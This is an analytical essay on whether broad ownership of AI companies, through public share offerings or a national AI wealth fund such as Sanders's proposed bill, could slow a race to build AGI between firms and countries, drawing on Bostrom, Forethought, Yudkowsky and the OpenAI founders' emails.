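When Bostrom wrote, anyone with a brokerage account could buy shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, but ordinary investors could not buy directly into OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, took over xAI in February 2026 and went public in June, raising $75 billion, a record at the time, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Anthropic broke the record on November 19 with an offering that eventually raised $93.5 billion at $83 a share. OpenAI has been preparing for a listing but is still private.

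| Developer | Large owners | Who controls the votes | Can the public buy shares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon (14.6%), Google (13.4%) | The seven founders; a separate trust elects most of the board | Yes, since November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Microsoft (about 27%) and the OpenAI Foundation (about 26%) in October 2025, before later funding rounds | The foundation, a nonprofit that appoints the board | Not directly |
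| xAI | Musk, who held about 42% of SpaceX before the takeover | Musk, who had about 79% of SpaceX's votes before the takeover | Yes, through SpaceX, since June 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, whose shares are widely held | Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with about 52% of Alphabet's votes at the end of 2024 | Yes, through Alphabet, since 2004 |

Profits are therefore far more open to outsiders than control is. Anthropic separates profit from control more sharply than Bostrom's illustration does. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the special share that gives the founders their voting majority carries no right to profit, though they also own ordinary shares. The trust's special share carries no right to profit either. Vonk (2026) explains in *Anthropic goes public* that the trust's five members have no financial stake in the company and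 elect four of the company's seven directors. The founders choose the other three.

Members of the public hold Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Anthropic warned them in its prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. Amazon and Google have no votes. The founders' extra power would pass to ordinary shareholders only when fewer than three founders remained in the company that holds their special share.

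The founders' voting control could help or hinder a slowdown. Anthropic's founders have told investors that they want to be able to move more slowly for the sake of safety, even if they lose ground to competitors. Shareholders who wanted faster growth could not outvote them, but neither could shareholders who wanted a pause if the founders chose to hurry. A foreign government could not buy enough shares to change that.

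Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its IPO for small investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). It appointed an investment platform, RetailBook, to reach buyers in Britain (Law360, *Anthropic Taps RetailBook For UK Shares Offer As Part Of IPO*), and opened the sale to the public in nine other European countries.

In its European sale, Anthropic offered up to 80.1 million shares, but only 9.7 million, less than a thousandth of the company, went to small investors in those countries and Switzerland. Vonk could not tell from the official notice whether few people had applied or Anthropic had sold the rest to others.

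Anyone who missed the offering could buy on the exchange, but the shares began trading at $111.50, a third above the offering price (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*). Many Americans will probably own some without choosing to, as index funds and retirement plans add the company. China's limits on moving money abroad stop most people there from buying American shares directly. Chinese citizens and institutions can still own a little through companies and funds that have invested in AI developers.

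Ownership of AI companies therefore moved much closer to Bostrom's model between the summer of 2025 and the end of 2026. It is hard to name a company or government that slowed down as a result. Perhaps some would have gone faster otherwise, but ownership has not changed enough among rivals, where it matters most. Hardly any of the new shareholders can influence a rival's project, and none of the new shares gives a rival much influence over Anthropic's.

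### What critics say, and how Bostrom replies

Some readers asked whether OGI was really a proposal, since companies are already building AGI with investors' money. Bostrom answers that under OGI governments would do more than let companies do as they like. He also thinks describing the present arrangement as a model helps people compare it with nationalization, which he wants them to resist. He grants that OGI offers little to anyone who wants AGI stopped altogether. He also grants that it has no special defense against an AI that tries to take power, but he thinks every model for developing AGI shares that danger.

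This is a reasonable defense of OGI as the least bad way to organize AGI development, but it gives weaker support to the idea that OGI would slow a race. Today's race developed under arrangements that already resembled OGI, so any slowing would have to come from the parts still missing, mainly voting rights for foreign investors and firm guarantees for their property.

A different objection is that a company serves its shareholders while everybody bears the risk of a disaster. Suppose releasing a system early could earn Alder an extra $200 billion but had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone. If ten million people owned Alder equally, each would gain $20,000, and some might accept the risk. The other eight billion people would face the same risk and receive none of the money.

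Bostrom replies that American law lets directors consider more than profit, especially in a public benefit corporation. He adds that shareholders would also care about how AGI affected their own lives, and that the government could step in if they cared too little. He answers critics who fear that executives would use AGI for their own purposes by saying that government officials misuse their positions too. He suspects the choice between executives and officials may depend on how much one trusts the particular people likely to be in charge.

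The example also shows how broad ownership could make a company more careful. If all eight billion people owned Alder equally, the early release would earn each of them $25, and hardly anyone would risk their life for that. This argument doesn't depend on what Birch does, so it may be a better reason to expect caution from OGI than the one Bostrom gives. But it requires far wider ownership than stock markets have ever produced, and owners who control such decisions. Anthropic's founders keep that control, so people who buy its shares get only the financial gain.

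Wei Dai, a computer scientist, finds it hard to accept that founders and early investors should get rich for what Dai regards as making the world less safe. Dai turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth about $1 billion, to avoid encouraging another company to join a dangerous race. The company is now worth around 1,500 times as much, although later share sales have diluted early stakes. Bostrom answers that the founders and investors put their money in under the existing rules, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterward. He says blame may be a better response than confiscation. He would allow higher taxes on the largest fortunes, such as an extra 10% on income above $1 trillion, as long as the total rate stayed well below 100%.

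Dai's objection matters for future races as well as past ones. People deciding whether to start another AGI company will look at what happened to the founders of the last few. A firm promise that they may keep most of their winnings encourages them to enter.

The most obvious objection is that poor people can't afford shares. Bostrom calls this unfortunate but argues that realistic alternatives, such as an American national project or a privately held company, would probably give them even less. He adds that governments, pension funds, charities and religious organizations could buy shares on their behalf and let them help decide how to vote the shares.

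Some people already have a financial stake in foreign companies through a state fund. Azerbaijan's oil fund invests part of its wealth in foreign stocks, so the village girl in the example from *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* may have a small, indirect claim on AI profits. Whether she benefits depends on how her government spends the returns. Most poor countries have no oil fund, so their governments would have to borrow or raise taxes to buy shares for their citizens.

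## The proposal that governments hold shares for their citizens

Backers of a public wealth fund for AI cite the Alaska Permanent Fund as their model. Alaska has put surplus oil revenue into the fund since 1976 and has paid residents a dividend from it since 1982. The fund now holds $91 billion. The 2026 dividend is $1,200 per resident, according to *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026). It was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. The fund also helps pay for the state government.

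A national AI fund would give even people with no savings a stake in the industry, but a fund that held only AI shares would lose value whenever AI companies did. Alaska collects part of the oil money instead of owning the oil companies, and invests it in many other businesses, so its savings could survive a collapse in the price of oil.

### How shares would enter the fund

A company could give shares to the fund, the government could buy them, or Congress could make companies hand them over. A gift costs taxpayers nothing, but the company chooses how much to give and on what terms. To buy shares, the federal government would probably have to borrow, because it already spends more than it collects. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 5% of the company would cost $42.6 billion. By Schena's count, the Trump administration has struck 30 deals since January 2025 in industries such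 as defense, energy and chips, and together they total only $27 billion. Congress could require a transfer of any size, but the existing owners would lose what the public gained and would probably sue.

The government would also have to decide how to handle voting rights. It could vote the shares itself, leave that to an independent board, or accept shares that carry no votes.

Citizens could receive cash, public services or shares of their own. Sam Altman suggested a mix of cash and shares in a 2021 essay, according to InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026). Every company above a certain value would hand over shares worth 2.5% of its value each year, and every American adult would get a yearly payment in cash and stock. If nobody sold the shares, the public would own about 5% of each company after two years and 22% after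 ten.

### What the companies and the White House have said

OpenAI's April 2026 proposal is less definite. Its Public Wealth Fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, "including those not invested in financial markets". The fund would invest in both AI companies and the broader economy, according to The Decoder, and could pay citizens directly. OpenAI calls the ideas "early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). In August it followed up with grants to 14 outside projects, announced in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

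In the summer, the Financial Times reported that Altman had discussed giving the federal government 5% of OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). This one-time transfer would be about equal to what Altman's 2021 plan would have taken from OpenAI every two years.

President Trump likes the general idea. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters on June 5 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had still not said how large a stake it wanted or what it would do with one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favored a public fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put the shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children under 18.

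The government may also lack the legal power to accept such a gift. Fortune (2026) reported on June 9 that the administration would probably need Congress's permission to hold the shares unless it routed them through a separate body with ties to the government.

Senator Sanders's bill lists Anthropic among the industry leaders who support an AI wealth fund and says that it "proposed" one, but the words the bill quotes come from *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025), a survey of other people's ideas that warns they don't necessarily represent the company's positions. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) comes closer to a position. It mentions "sovereign wealth models" and ways of sharing equity as things that might be needed if AI caused unprecedented unemployment, though Anthropic says it is less certain about the right answers in that case. For a milder rise in unemployment,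 to about 5%, Anthropic would give more people access to government-backed investment accounts and let those accounts hold stakes in AI companies. In early July, a source told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake.

### The bill for a 50% stake

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on June 18. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, on any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. This includes developers of large models, owners of AI data centers, and makers of AI chips and advanced robots. A company with other lines of business, such as Alphabet, would have to split off its AI business within 90 days.

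Companies would pay with new shares. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from a center-right think tank, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to issue another 100 and give them to the Treasury. The stake of someone who owned 10 of the original shares would fall from 10% to 5%. The fund would receive half of every class of shares, so founders could not keep control by holding a class with extra votes. If the company later issued more shares to investors or employees, it would owe the fund an equal number.

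A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares. The president would appoint the members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to the same party, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block almost anything that needed a majority of shareholders, but it would need the support of at least one other shareholder to pass its own measures.

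The commission would also choose as many directors as its votes allowed. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could put these goals ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. A director could therefore vote to delay a risky system without showing that the delay was good for business. Sanders said in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office's announcement of the bill, that the American people "must have the ability to slow it down".

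Sanders's bill went to a committee on the day he introduced it and was still there in August, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). It had no cosponsors at its launch, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. Trump first suggested a fund of the administration's own in February 2025, but at the end of July 2026 Schena saw little progress. No law or signed agreement to create an AI fund has come to light since.

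The nearest thing to a transfer is a private gift. Bessent said on November 20 that one of Anthropic's founders would soon make a large donation to Trump Accounts, but he did not name the founder or the amount (EconoTimes, *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation*, 2026). These accounts invest in funds that track the whole American stock market, so children get a small stake in many companies and the government gets no shareholder votes.

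### What each person would own

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at June 2026 valuations. The table compares this with gifts of 5% from OpenAI and from Anthropic, using Anthropic's November value of about $1.5 trillion. It uses populations of about 342 million for the United States and 8.2 billion for the world.

| Public stake | Value of the shares | Per US resident | Per person worldwide | Yearly payout per US resident, at 5% of the value |
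|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 | $6 |
| 5% of Anthropic | $75 billion | $219 | $9 | $11 |
| Half of the largest AI companies | $7 trillion | about $20,500 | about $850 | about $1,020 |

Every column except the last shows a one-time value. Citizens could spend the $125 only if the fund sold all its OpenAI shares. A fund that paid out 5% of its value each year, as Sanders proposes, would send each American about $6 a year from OpenAI's gift.

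Alaska's fund holds more than $120,000 for each of the state's about 740,000 residents, six times what Sanders's fund would hold per American. Its dividend is still only a little larger than the one Sanders's fund would pay, partly because Alaska's fund also supports the state budget. Sanders's bill would likewise let Congress spend some of the money on health care, education, housing and the environment, which would leave less for payments.

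It is also unclear where the cash would come from. A payout of 5% on $7 trillion is $350 billion a year. The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell its shares, so the obvious source is dividends. But the fund would own only half of each company, and the other shareholders would receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia together earned only about $510 billion from all their businesses in the financial years described earlier, and OpenAI still loses money.

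The commission could sell some shares instead, but the public's stake would shrink below half. The estimate of $7 trillion is also probably too high, because investors would pay less for a company once half its votes belonged to a commission that could put other goals ahead of profit. The $1,000 dividend is therefore better understood as a hope for a time when AI companies earn far more than they do now.

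### What Americans told a pollster

In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 69% of adults asked one version of a question supported a law that would make AI companies give half their stock to "a fund owned by the American public". Only 21% supported it strongly, while 48% did so "somewhat". Respondents read that a senator had proposed the law. Press reports in July said that 69% of Americans would make AI companies hand over half their stock, but only 849 of the 1,690 adults surveyed saw this version of the question. Verasight, a polling company, sponsored the survey itself and ran it online on June 18 and 19.

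The other 841 people saw the same question with Sanders's name in it, and 64% were in favor. With samples of this size, the five-point difference could be due to chance. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) shows that support among Republicans was 59% without the name and 48% with it.

The published answers include no "don't know", so people who had never thought about the idea seem to have had to pick a side. The question also didn't mention any cost, such as the loss to pension savers who already own the shares. Another Verasight poll that June let people choose from a list of AI policies, and the most popular, a tax to fund a dividend, got 39.9% (*Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*). Most Americans seem open to public ownership, but the 69% is weak evidence of how many would still want it after hearing the arguments against it.

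### A regulator that owns what it regulates

Supporters make two main arguments, one about legitimacy and the other about income. Sanders's bill calls AI a public resource because developers built it from humanity's books, code, research and conversations. Its supporters conclude that the public should share the proceeds and have a say in how companies use the technology. On income, Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argues that as machines create more of the value, money will flow to "those who 'own the robots'" and away from people who live on wages. If so, people will need to own part of the industry to share in its growth.

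The second argument supports a national fund better than the argument from legitimacy does, since any country whose workers are losing income has reason to want another source. If AI's value comes from the writing and research of all humanity, as the argument from legitimacy holds, Americans have no special claim to half of it.

Critics worry most that owning shares would make the government a more lenient regulator. The government writes the safety rules for AI companies, and if it held a large stake, it would lose money whenever a strict rule lowered their value. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* warns that public ownership would give the government a reason to remove regulations that hinder the companies.

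How much this matters depends on the size of the stake. Suppose a new testing rule would delay the next generation of AI systems and cut the value of every AI company by 10%. A government that held 5% of OpenAI would lose about $4.3 billion, which hardly matters to the federal budget. Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion. The yearly payment to each American would fall by about $100, and voters would complain to Congress.

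The government already has some of this conflict without owning any shares. It taxes corporate profits at 21%, so it collects more from an extra dollar of OpenAI's taxable profit than a 5% shareholder would. But a company that makes no profit owes none of this tax, while its shares can fall on the day a senator proposes a strict rule. Voters also don't get a yearly letter saying how much the tax on OpenAI earned them.

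OpenAI's version of the fund would reduce the conflict of interest by investing across the wider economy. Non-voting shares would not reduce it, because the fund would still lose money when the companies did. Sanders's bill addresses part of the problem by requiring the commission to value public safety, but Congress would receive the payout and still write the rules.

If a company voluntarily gives the government shares, people may suspect it is buying protection. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. For example, if OpenAI's owners saw a one-in-five chance of a law that would halve the company's value, their expected loss would be 10%. Giving away 5% of the company to remove that risk would leave them better off on average.

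The conflict would be worse if the government owned part of one company and none of its competitors. In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's most advanced models over concerns about their safeguards, and later lifted them. If the government had owned part of OpenAI at the time, Anthropic could reasonably have asked whether the controls were meant to protect the public or its investment in OpenAI. The American Action Forum also expects companies to use their government directors to win contracts and keep new competitors out.

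Other critics say that taking half of a company would scare off investors and drive AI development abroad, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half*. To prevent companies from escaping by moving their headquarters, Sanders's bill would treat a company that moved as American if its old shareholders still owned most of it, or if its managers and much of its business stayed in the United States. Investors could still put money into new companies abroad.

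### What a national fund does to a race between countries

Within one country, a fund could make a race less intense. If it owned half of Alder and half of another American developer, it would collect the same amount whichever won. It would have little reason to hurry either one, and it would want both of them to avoid a disaster. The private owners would also compete for half as much money.

Sanders's commission would have the votes to press both companies to pause for six months. But the bill forbids it to vote its shares in any way that coordinates competitors' conduct, and a joint pause would probably break that rule. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban, since the commission's directors would pursue the same goals at every company. The Forum considers this a danger to competition, but people who want American developers to slow down together would see it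 as an advantage of the bill.

The fund does much less to slow the race with Birch, which is in another country. Suppose the fund holds half of Alder, and Alder wins a prize worth 100. Alder's private owners get 50 and American citizens get 50. Birch's side gets nothing, as it would without the fund. Alder's managers may be less eager to win, but the two countries are still racing for a prize worth 100.

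The transfer could even widen the gap between winning and losing, because it would shrink foreign shareholders' stakes along with everyone else's. In the earlier example, the owners of Alder and Birch each held 20% of the other company, and the gap was 60. If each government then took half of its own country's company in new shares, each foreign stake would fall to 10%. The winning country would keep 90 and the losing country would get 10, a gap of 80. Such a fund therefore works against Bostrom's plan, which relies on foreigners owning a large part of the winner.

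Public ownership might also make a government keener to win the AI race. Washington already has military reasons to want American companies ahead, so the money may add little to its motives, but it could matter more to voters. In Verasight's June survey, 46% of people were very concerned about AI that humans could no longer control, and only 25% about falling behind China. A politician who wanted to slow AI development might therefore find support now. If every household received a check that depended on American AI companies, some of those voters might change their minds.

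On the other hand, Sanders's commission could use its votes to slow Alder down even if Birch kept going, and it would not need a share of the profits to do so. Whether it would be willing to would depend on how far ahead Alder was, and on whether its members cared more about public safety or about losing to Birch.

A public fund would have a different effect if it bought shares abroad. Schena notes that Canada, Britain, South Korea and Saudi Arabia have begun planning AI-focused funds. If Birch's government used such a fund to buy part of Alder, its citizens would gain from Alder's success, much as they would under open global investment. The American proposals offer foreigners no such gain. OpenAI's April paper says that solutions "must ultimately be global", but the fund it proposes is for citizens.

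Sharing an American fund with the whole world would matter to a rival only if the fund were very large. A country of 1.4 billion people would get about $7 billion from OpenAI's 5%, and no great power would accept that as compensation for losing the race. The same country's share of Sanders's $7 trillion would be about $1.2 trillion, which might be worth negotiating over, but Sanders's bill reserves the money for people in the United States.

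## The objection that the race is for control, not money

Suppose Congress opened Sanders's $7 trillion fund to the whole world, and the American government offered Birch's country its $1.2 trillion share in return for slowing down. The country's leaders might still refuse. If they fear that Alder's AI will give the United States the power to disarm them, or to spread ideals they hate, the share would not reduce that danger. Skeptics think the most determined racers all have fears like these, so sharing the money would resolve only the least important part of the contest.

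### Why a dividend may not reassure a rival

Forethought explains how control could matter more than profit. Whoever builds the first AGI must decide what rules it follows, and unless the builders arrange otherwise, the project's governing board will make the final decision on those rules. If AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, that board could become something close to a world government. It might choose to return power to other countries, but nobody could force it to. In a private company, the power would go to the chief executive or, at best, to the largest shareholders.

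Birch's leaders would then depend on Alder's goodwill for everything, including the dividend. Forethought warns that excluded countries might take drastic steps to avoid this, such as stealing the leading AI, cutting corners on safety or launching an attack. It recommends offering them both major benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty. A payment provides only the benefits. Forethought would still be reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power over the project, so some of the most worried rivals would have to take the reassurances on trust.

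Companies can fear each other's values too. One reader of *OpenAI email archives*, a post on the forum LessWrong that collects documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, quotes a New York Times account of an argument between Musk and Larry Page, one of Google's founders. Page described a future in which people merge with machines and the best of many competing kinds of intelligence wins. Musk answered that the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favors humans over digital life, and Musk later said the insult was "the last straw". Musk helped found OpenAI as a competitor to Google in 2015.

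Google had been publicly traded for eleven years by then, and Musk could have bought many of its shares. They would have given him part of the profits if the future he was trying to prevent came about, but people who think a rival's success will end humanity have little use for shares in that rival.

### Which wants money can satisfy

The leaders of Birch probably want several things at once, and a payout would do more for some of these wants than for others.

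| What Birch's leaders want | Would a large payout satisfy them? | What else might help |
|---|---|---|
| Health, comfort and long lives for their people | Yes, if they trusted it to arrive | Access to Alder's medicines and products |
| To rank above Alder | No | Nothing that Alder would also accept |
| Safety from Alder's government | Only in part | Limits on military use, inspections, a share of control |
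| A future that follows their own ideals | Only in part | A say in the values that the AI serves |

The first row contains the resource-satiable wants. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate them with an official who cares a lot about people who eat meat and a little about farm animals. In a poor economy, the official allows factory farming because it keeps meat cheap. As the economy grows, the cost of banning it becomes trivial, and even a slight concern for animals is enough for the official to ban it. By the same reasoning, an extremely rich country might be able to give everyone on Earth an excellent life for 0.1% of its output. Whether it gave 0.1% or 10% would then matter much less than whether it gave anything at all.

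Bostrom and colleagues limit this argument to values that meet little direct opposition and lose out only because resources are scarce. Hardly anyone wants farm animals to suffer for its own sake, so wealth can end the conflict over how they are treated. But if Birch's leaders want the whole world to live under their political system and Alder's leaders want nobody to, both sides can become a thousand times richer without getting closer to agreement.

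A country's safety depends partly on how powerful it is relative to other countries. Bostrom notes that a large enough gap in economic development would probably also create a gap in military power. A dividend that made Birch's country ten times richer could therefore leave it less safe if Alder's country became a hundred times richer over the same period.

A share of the profits helps people who want more of something, such as scientific discovery or happy lives, because they can pay for it, but it doesn't help people who want something to happen everywhere or nowhere. A founder of Birch who believes that nobody should ever create conscious machines to do forced labor can't ensure that with 20% of Alder's profits while Alder spends the other 80% as it likes.

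### A thousand galaxies

Bostrom gives an extreme version of the argument from abundance. If superintelligence opened up the resources of space and one person owned 1,000 galaxies, that person could give away 0.1% of them and provide everyone alive with 10 solar systems. The arithmetic works, because 0.1% is one galaxy, and a galaxy like ours has at least 100 billion stars, or about 12 for each of the world's 8.2 billion people.

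Ten solar systems would meet almost any personal want that doesn't involve being ahead of other people. The owner would need to be only slightly generous, and Bostrom thinks at least one of the major investors in today's leading AI companies probably is. Nonprofits that own parts of those companies could make similar gifts, and a government that taxed the profits could do so through foreign aid for less than 1% of its country's output. If so, the people of Birch's country might get everything they need without winning the race or owning shares in the winner.

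But Bostrom also explains why this prospect might not reassure anyone beforehand. The resources of space may turn out to be unavailable, perhaps because somebody else has a claim to them. States, charities and rich people who are generous now might behave differently after such an upheaval. Many racers also want to outrank others. And even people whom the gift would fully satisfy may not find it "realistic" enough to stop them from trying desperately to secure a larger share for themselves.

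He thinks a shareholding would reassure them more, because they could watch its value rise. That is a good argument for owning shares instead of hoping for charity, but it applies only to wants that wealth can satisfy.

The illustration would also do little to persuade racers with very large ambitions, including generous ones. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that a civilization from Earth could reach between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars. Ten solar systems are at most one part in 10¹⁷ of that total. This share would be enough for someone who wants a comfortable life, but almost nothing to a founder who hopes to fill the reachable universe with happy people.

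Such a founder would also gain less from an early agreement to split the prize evenly, which appeals mainly to owners who value the first half of a fortune more than the second. If every star matters equally to the founder, getting half of them for certain is worth as much as an even chance of getting all of them. The agreement would then have no value as insurance against losing, though it would still appeal to the founder if it made a disaster less likely.

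### Sharing the values instead

One response is to share control over the AI's purpose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, proposed a way to do this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). A superintelligence would work out what all living people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. It would then act on the wishes these improved versions of people shared.

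One of Yudkowsky's reasons for including everyone was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the design. If Alder and Birch were each building an AI to serve the same combined wishes, who finished first would matter much less to either of them.

Yudkowsky tries the idea on an extreme case, in which al-Qaeda programmers are building a superintelligence and sincerely fear making a terrible mistake. They ask themselves what advice they would give to an American atheist doing the same job. Telling the American to obey the Qur'an would be useless. They would do better to suggest counting the considered wishes of the whole world, which at least includes Muslims. Yudkowsky would give the terrorists the same advice. Each side would most like to impose its own values, but would rather have a shared design than live under the other side's values.

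Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, compares this to a dispute between two scientists about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program a preferred figure into a machine, and both would reject a figure in between. But they could agree to have the machine work out the answer from the evidence, since each expects to be proved right. Such an agreement, like a promise to share a windfall, is easier to reach before anyone knows the result.

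Yudkowsky was unsure how far the argument went. He set aside projects whose leaders simply wanted to take over the world, and projects too careless to suspect that they might be wrong. As to whether the rest would still have anything to fight over, he wrote, "I honestly don't know." The projects he set aside are the ones others have most reason to fear. Hibbard (2005) objected in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* that Yudkowsky was discounting the politics that would come before superintelligence.

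Equal treatment may provoke opposition. A reader of Arbital's account pointed out that giving every living person the same weight would sharply reduce the influence of nearly every AI researcher, investor and regulator, the people who would have to agree to it. Arbital suggests protecting the project's contributors with a veto over the result, based on their combined wishes. But if Alder's backers get that veto by winning, Alder and Birch again have a reason to race.

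Pooling values can also go wrong in a way that pooling money does not. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing a problem in one method of bargaining, under which a single person picked at random would control everything if the talks failed. Suppose 1% of people are cruel, and the world they would create is 100 times as bad for everyone else as a good world would be good. For the other 99%, a failure of the talks is then worth

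0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01,

which is slightly worse than getting nothing. The cruel 1% could therefore demand almost everything as the price of an agreement. If they held 1% of Alder's shares instead, they would collect 1% of its profits. Other bargaining methods may avoid this trap, but the example shows how much depends on details that negotiators could easily get wrong.

Arbital also describes coherent extrapolated volition as far too difficult for a first attempt at superhuman AI. A developer would start with an AI that carried out limited tasks, use it to get past the immediate danger, and turn to humanity's wishes later. So Birch would have to trust Alder to hold enormous power for a while and then use it as promised.

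Birch also could not easily check whether Alder was keeping its word. An accountant can confirm that a company has paid $488 billion to a distributor, but nobody can reliably confirm, by examining an advanced AI, whose wishes it will serve. This is the main practical reason to start with money. An agreement on values would address the racers' fears more directly, but they could write, sign and audit an agreement on payments much sooner.

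Forethought prefers to share the decisions and leave the long-term rules open. It suggests that a group of democratic countries run the first AGI project under temporary rules, with a binding agreement to renegotiate them after a set number of years. Members would have votes as well as benefits, but countries outside the group would still be relying on promises.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other

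The strength of this objection depends on what the racers want. For companies, some of the best evidence comes from the emails in Musk's lawsuit.

In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that the technology belong to the world through a nonprofit. A month later he proposed paying researchers partly in shares of Y Combinator, the startup investor he then ran, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. Five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world whenever the answer wasn't obvious. The plan removed most of the profit motive but left control with very few people.

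In February 2016, Musk told OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017, Brockman and fellow co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk that they too feared an "AGI dictatorship" under DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. They added that Musk's own terms for a new company would let him become a dictator if he chose to.

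These fears may have had little to do with real differences in values. One commenter on the emails finds the alarm about Hassabis strange, because Hassabis seems to hold ordinary humanist values. If that is right, people may fear even a rival with similar ideals, and agreeing on values would solve less of the problem than Yudkowsky hoped.

OpenAI's launch in December 2015 was also a rough test of whether a promise to share would calm a competitor. It began as a nonprofit that promised to benefit all of humanity and had no duty to make money, which went further than any windfall clause. On the day of the announcement, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff "massive counteroffers" to kill the project. OpenAI raised everyone's salary by $100,000 the next day. Its promise did not prevent a contest between the two, though this is weak evidence against pledges,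 because few people expected a windfall soon and DeepMind may only have wanted to keep good researchers.

The 2017 negotiations are more revealing, because the founders had to discuss money and control together. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk said he needed majority ownership and full control of a new for-profit company, wanted $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars, and mentioned his children controlling AGI when discussing succession. OpenAI published this account while it was fighting Musk in court, but the emails support part of it. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly and hoped to end up with about a quarter of the influence on a larger board.

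A large enough payout could have funded the city Musk wanted on Mars. Its $80 billion cost is less than a tenth of what OpenAI was worth by March 2026. But no payout would have given him control, or relieved his fear of what Google would do with AGI.

Sutskever and Brockman came closer to accepting money in place of control. In the same September email, they admitted that the prospect of a financial return had been driving their decisions and that this was why they had not pressed Musk about his power over the company. "We thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" they wrote. For a time, their shareholding led them to stop contesting who would control AGI, which is the effect that supporters of sharing hope for.

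They then decided this had been a mistake, because they had not seriously considered what would happen if they succeeded. That is discouraging for anyone hoping to slow a race with shares. If a financial stake satisfies people only while AGI seems remote, it will stop working as the race becomes dangerous.

Other limits on profit have not kept developers out of the race either. OpenAI went on competing while it capped its investors' returns. Anthropic's founders have pledged most of their shares to charity, and the company has committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Elon Musk and Sam Altman are accusing each other of scamming investors* that in July 2026 OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX released competing models one day apart, and Altman and Musk then accused each other of scamming investors. These companies might have moved faster without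 limits on profit, but nobody can observe what they would have done.

### How far to trust what racers say

People write about their motives for a purpose. Musk told Altman that the whole point of OpenAI's launch announcement was to attract talent, and a noble mission helps with that. Altman sent his message about Google to Musk, who already distrusted Google and whose support he wanted. The emails became public through a lawsuit in which each side had reason to release the passages that helped its case.

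Each side also claimed to be acting on principle and accused the other of self-interest. Musk's lawyer told the jury that OpenAI's leaders "stole a charity" (Legum, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*, 2026). OpenAI accused Musk of using the courts to help xAI, the for-profit competitor he founded in 2023. Altman said of Musk, "He's a competitor and we're doing well" (ABC News, *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*). The jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), but the verdict doesn't establish what either man wanted.

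People can also be wrong about their own motives. A wish for rank, for example, can feel like a duty to protect humanity. A commenter on the emails suspects that even if Musk had never quarreled with Page, he would have found some other fault with his competitors, because people like him want to do the most important thing and believe they can do it best.

The emails show that the founders worried about who would control AGI years before there were large profits to divide, but they can't prove that the founders would have worked as hard without the prospect of wealth or fame.

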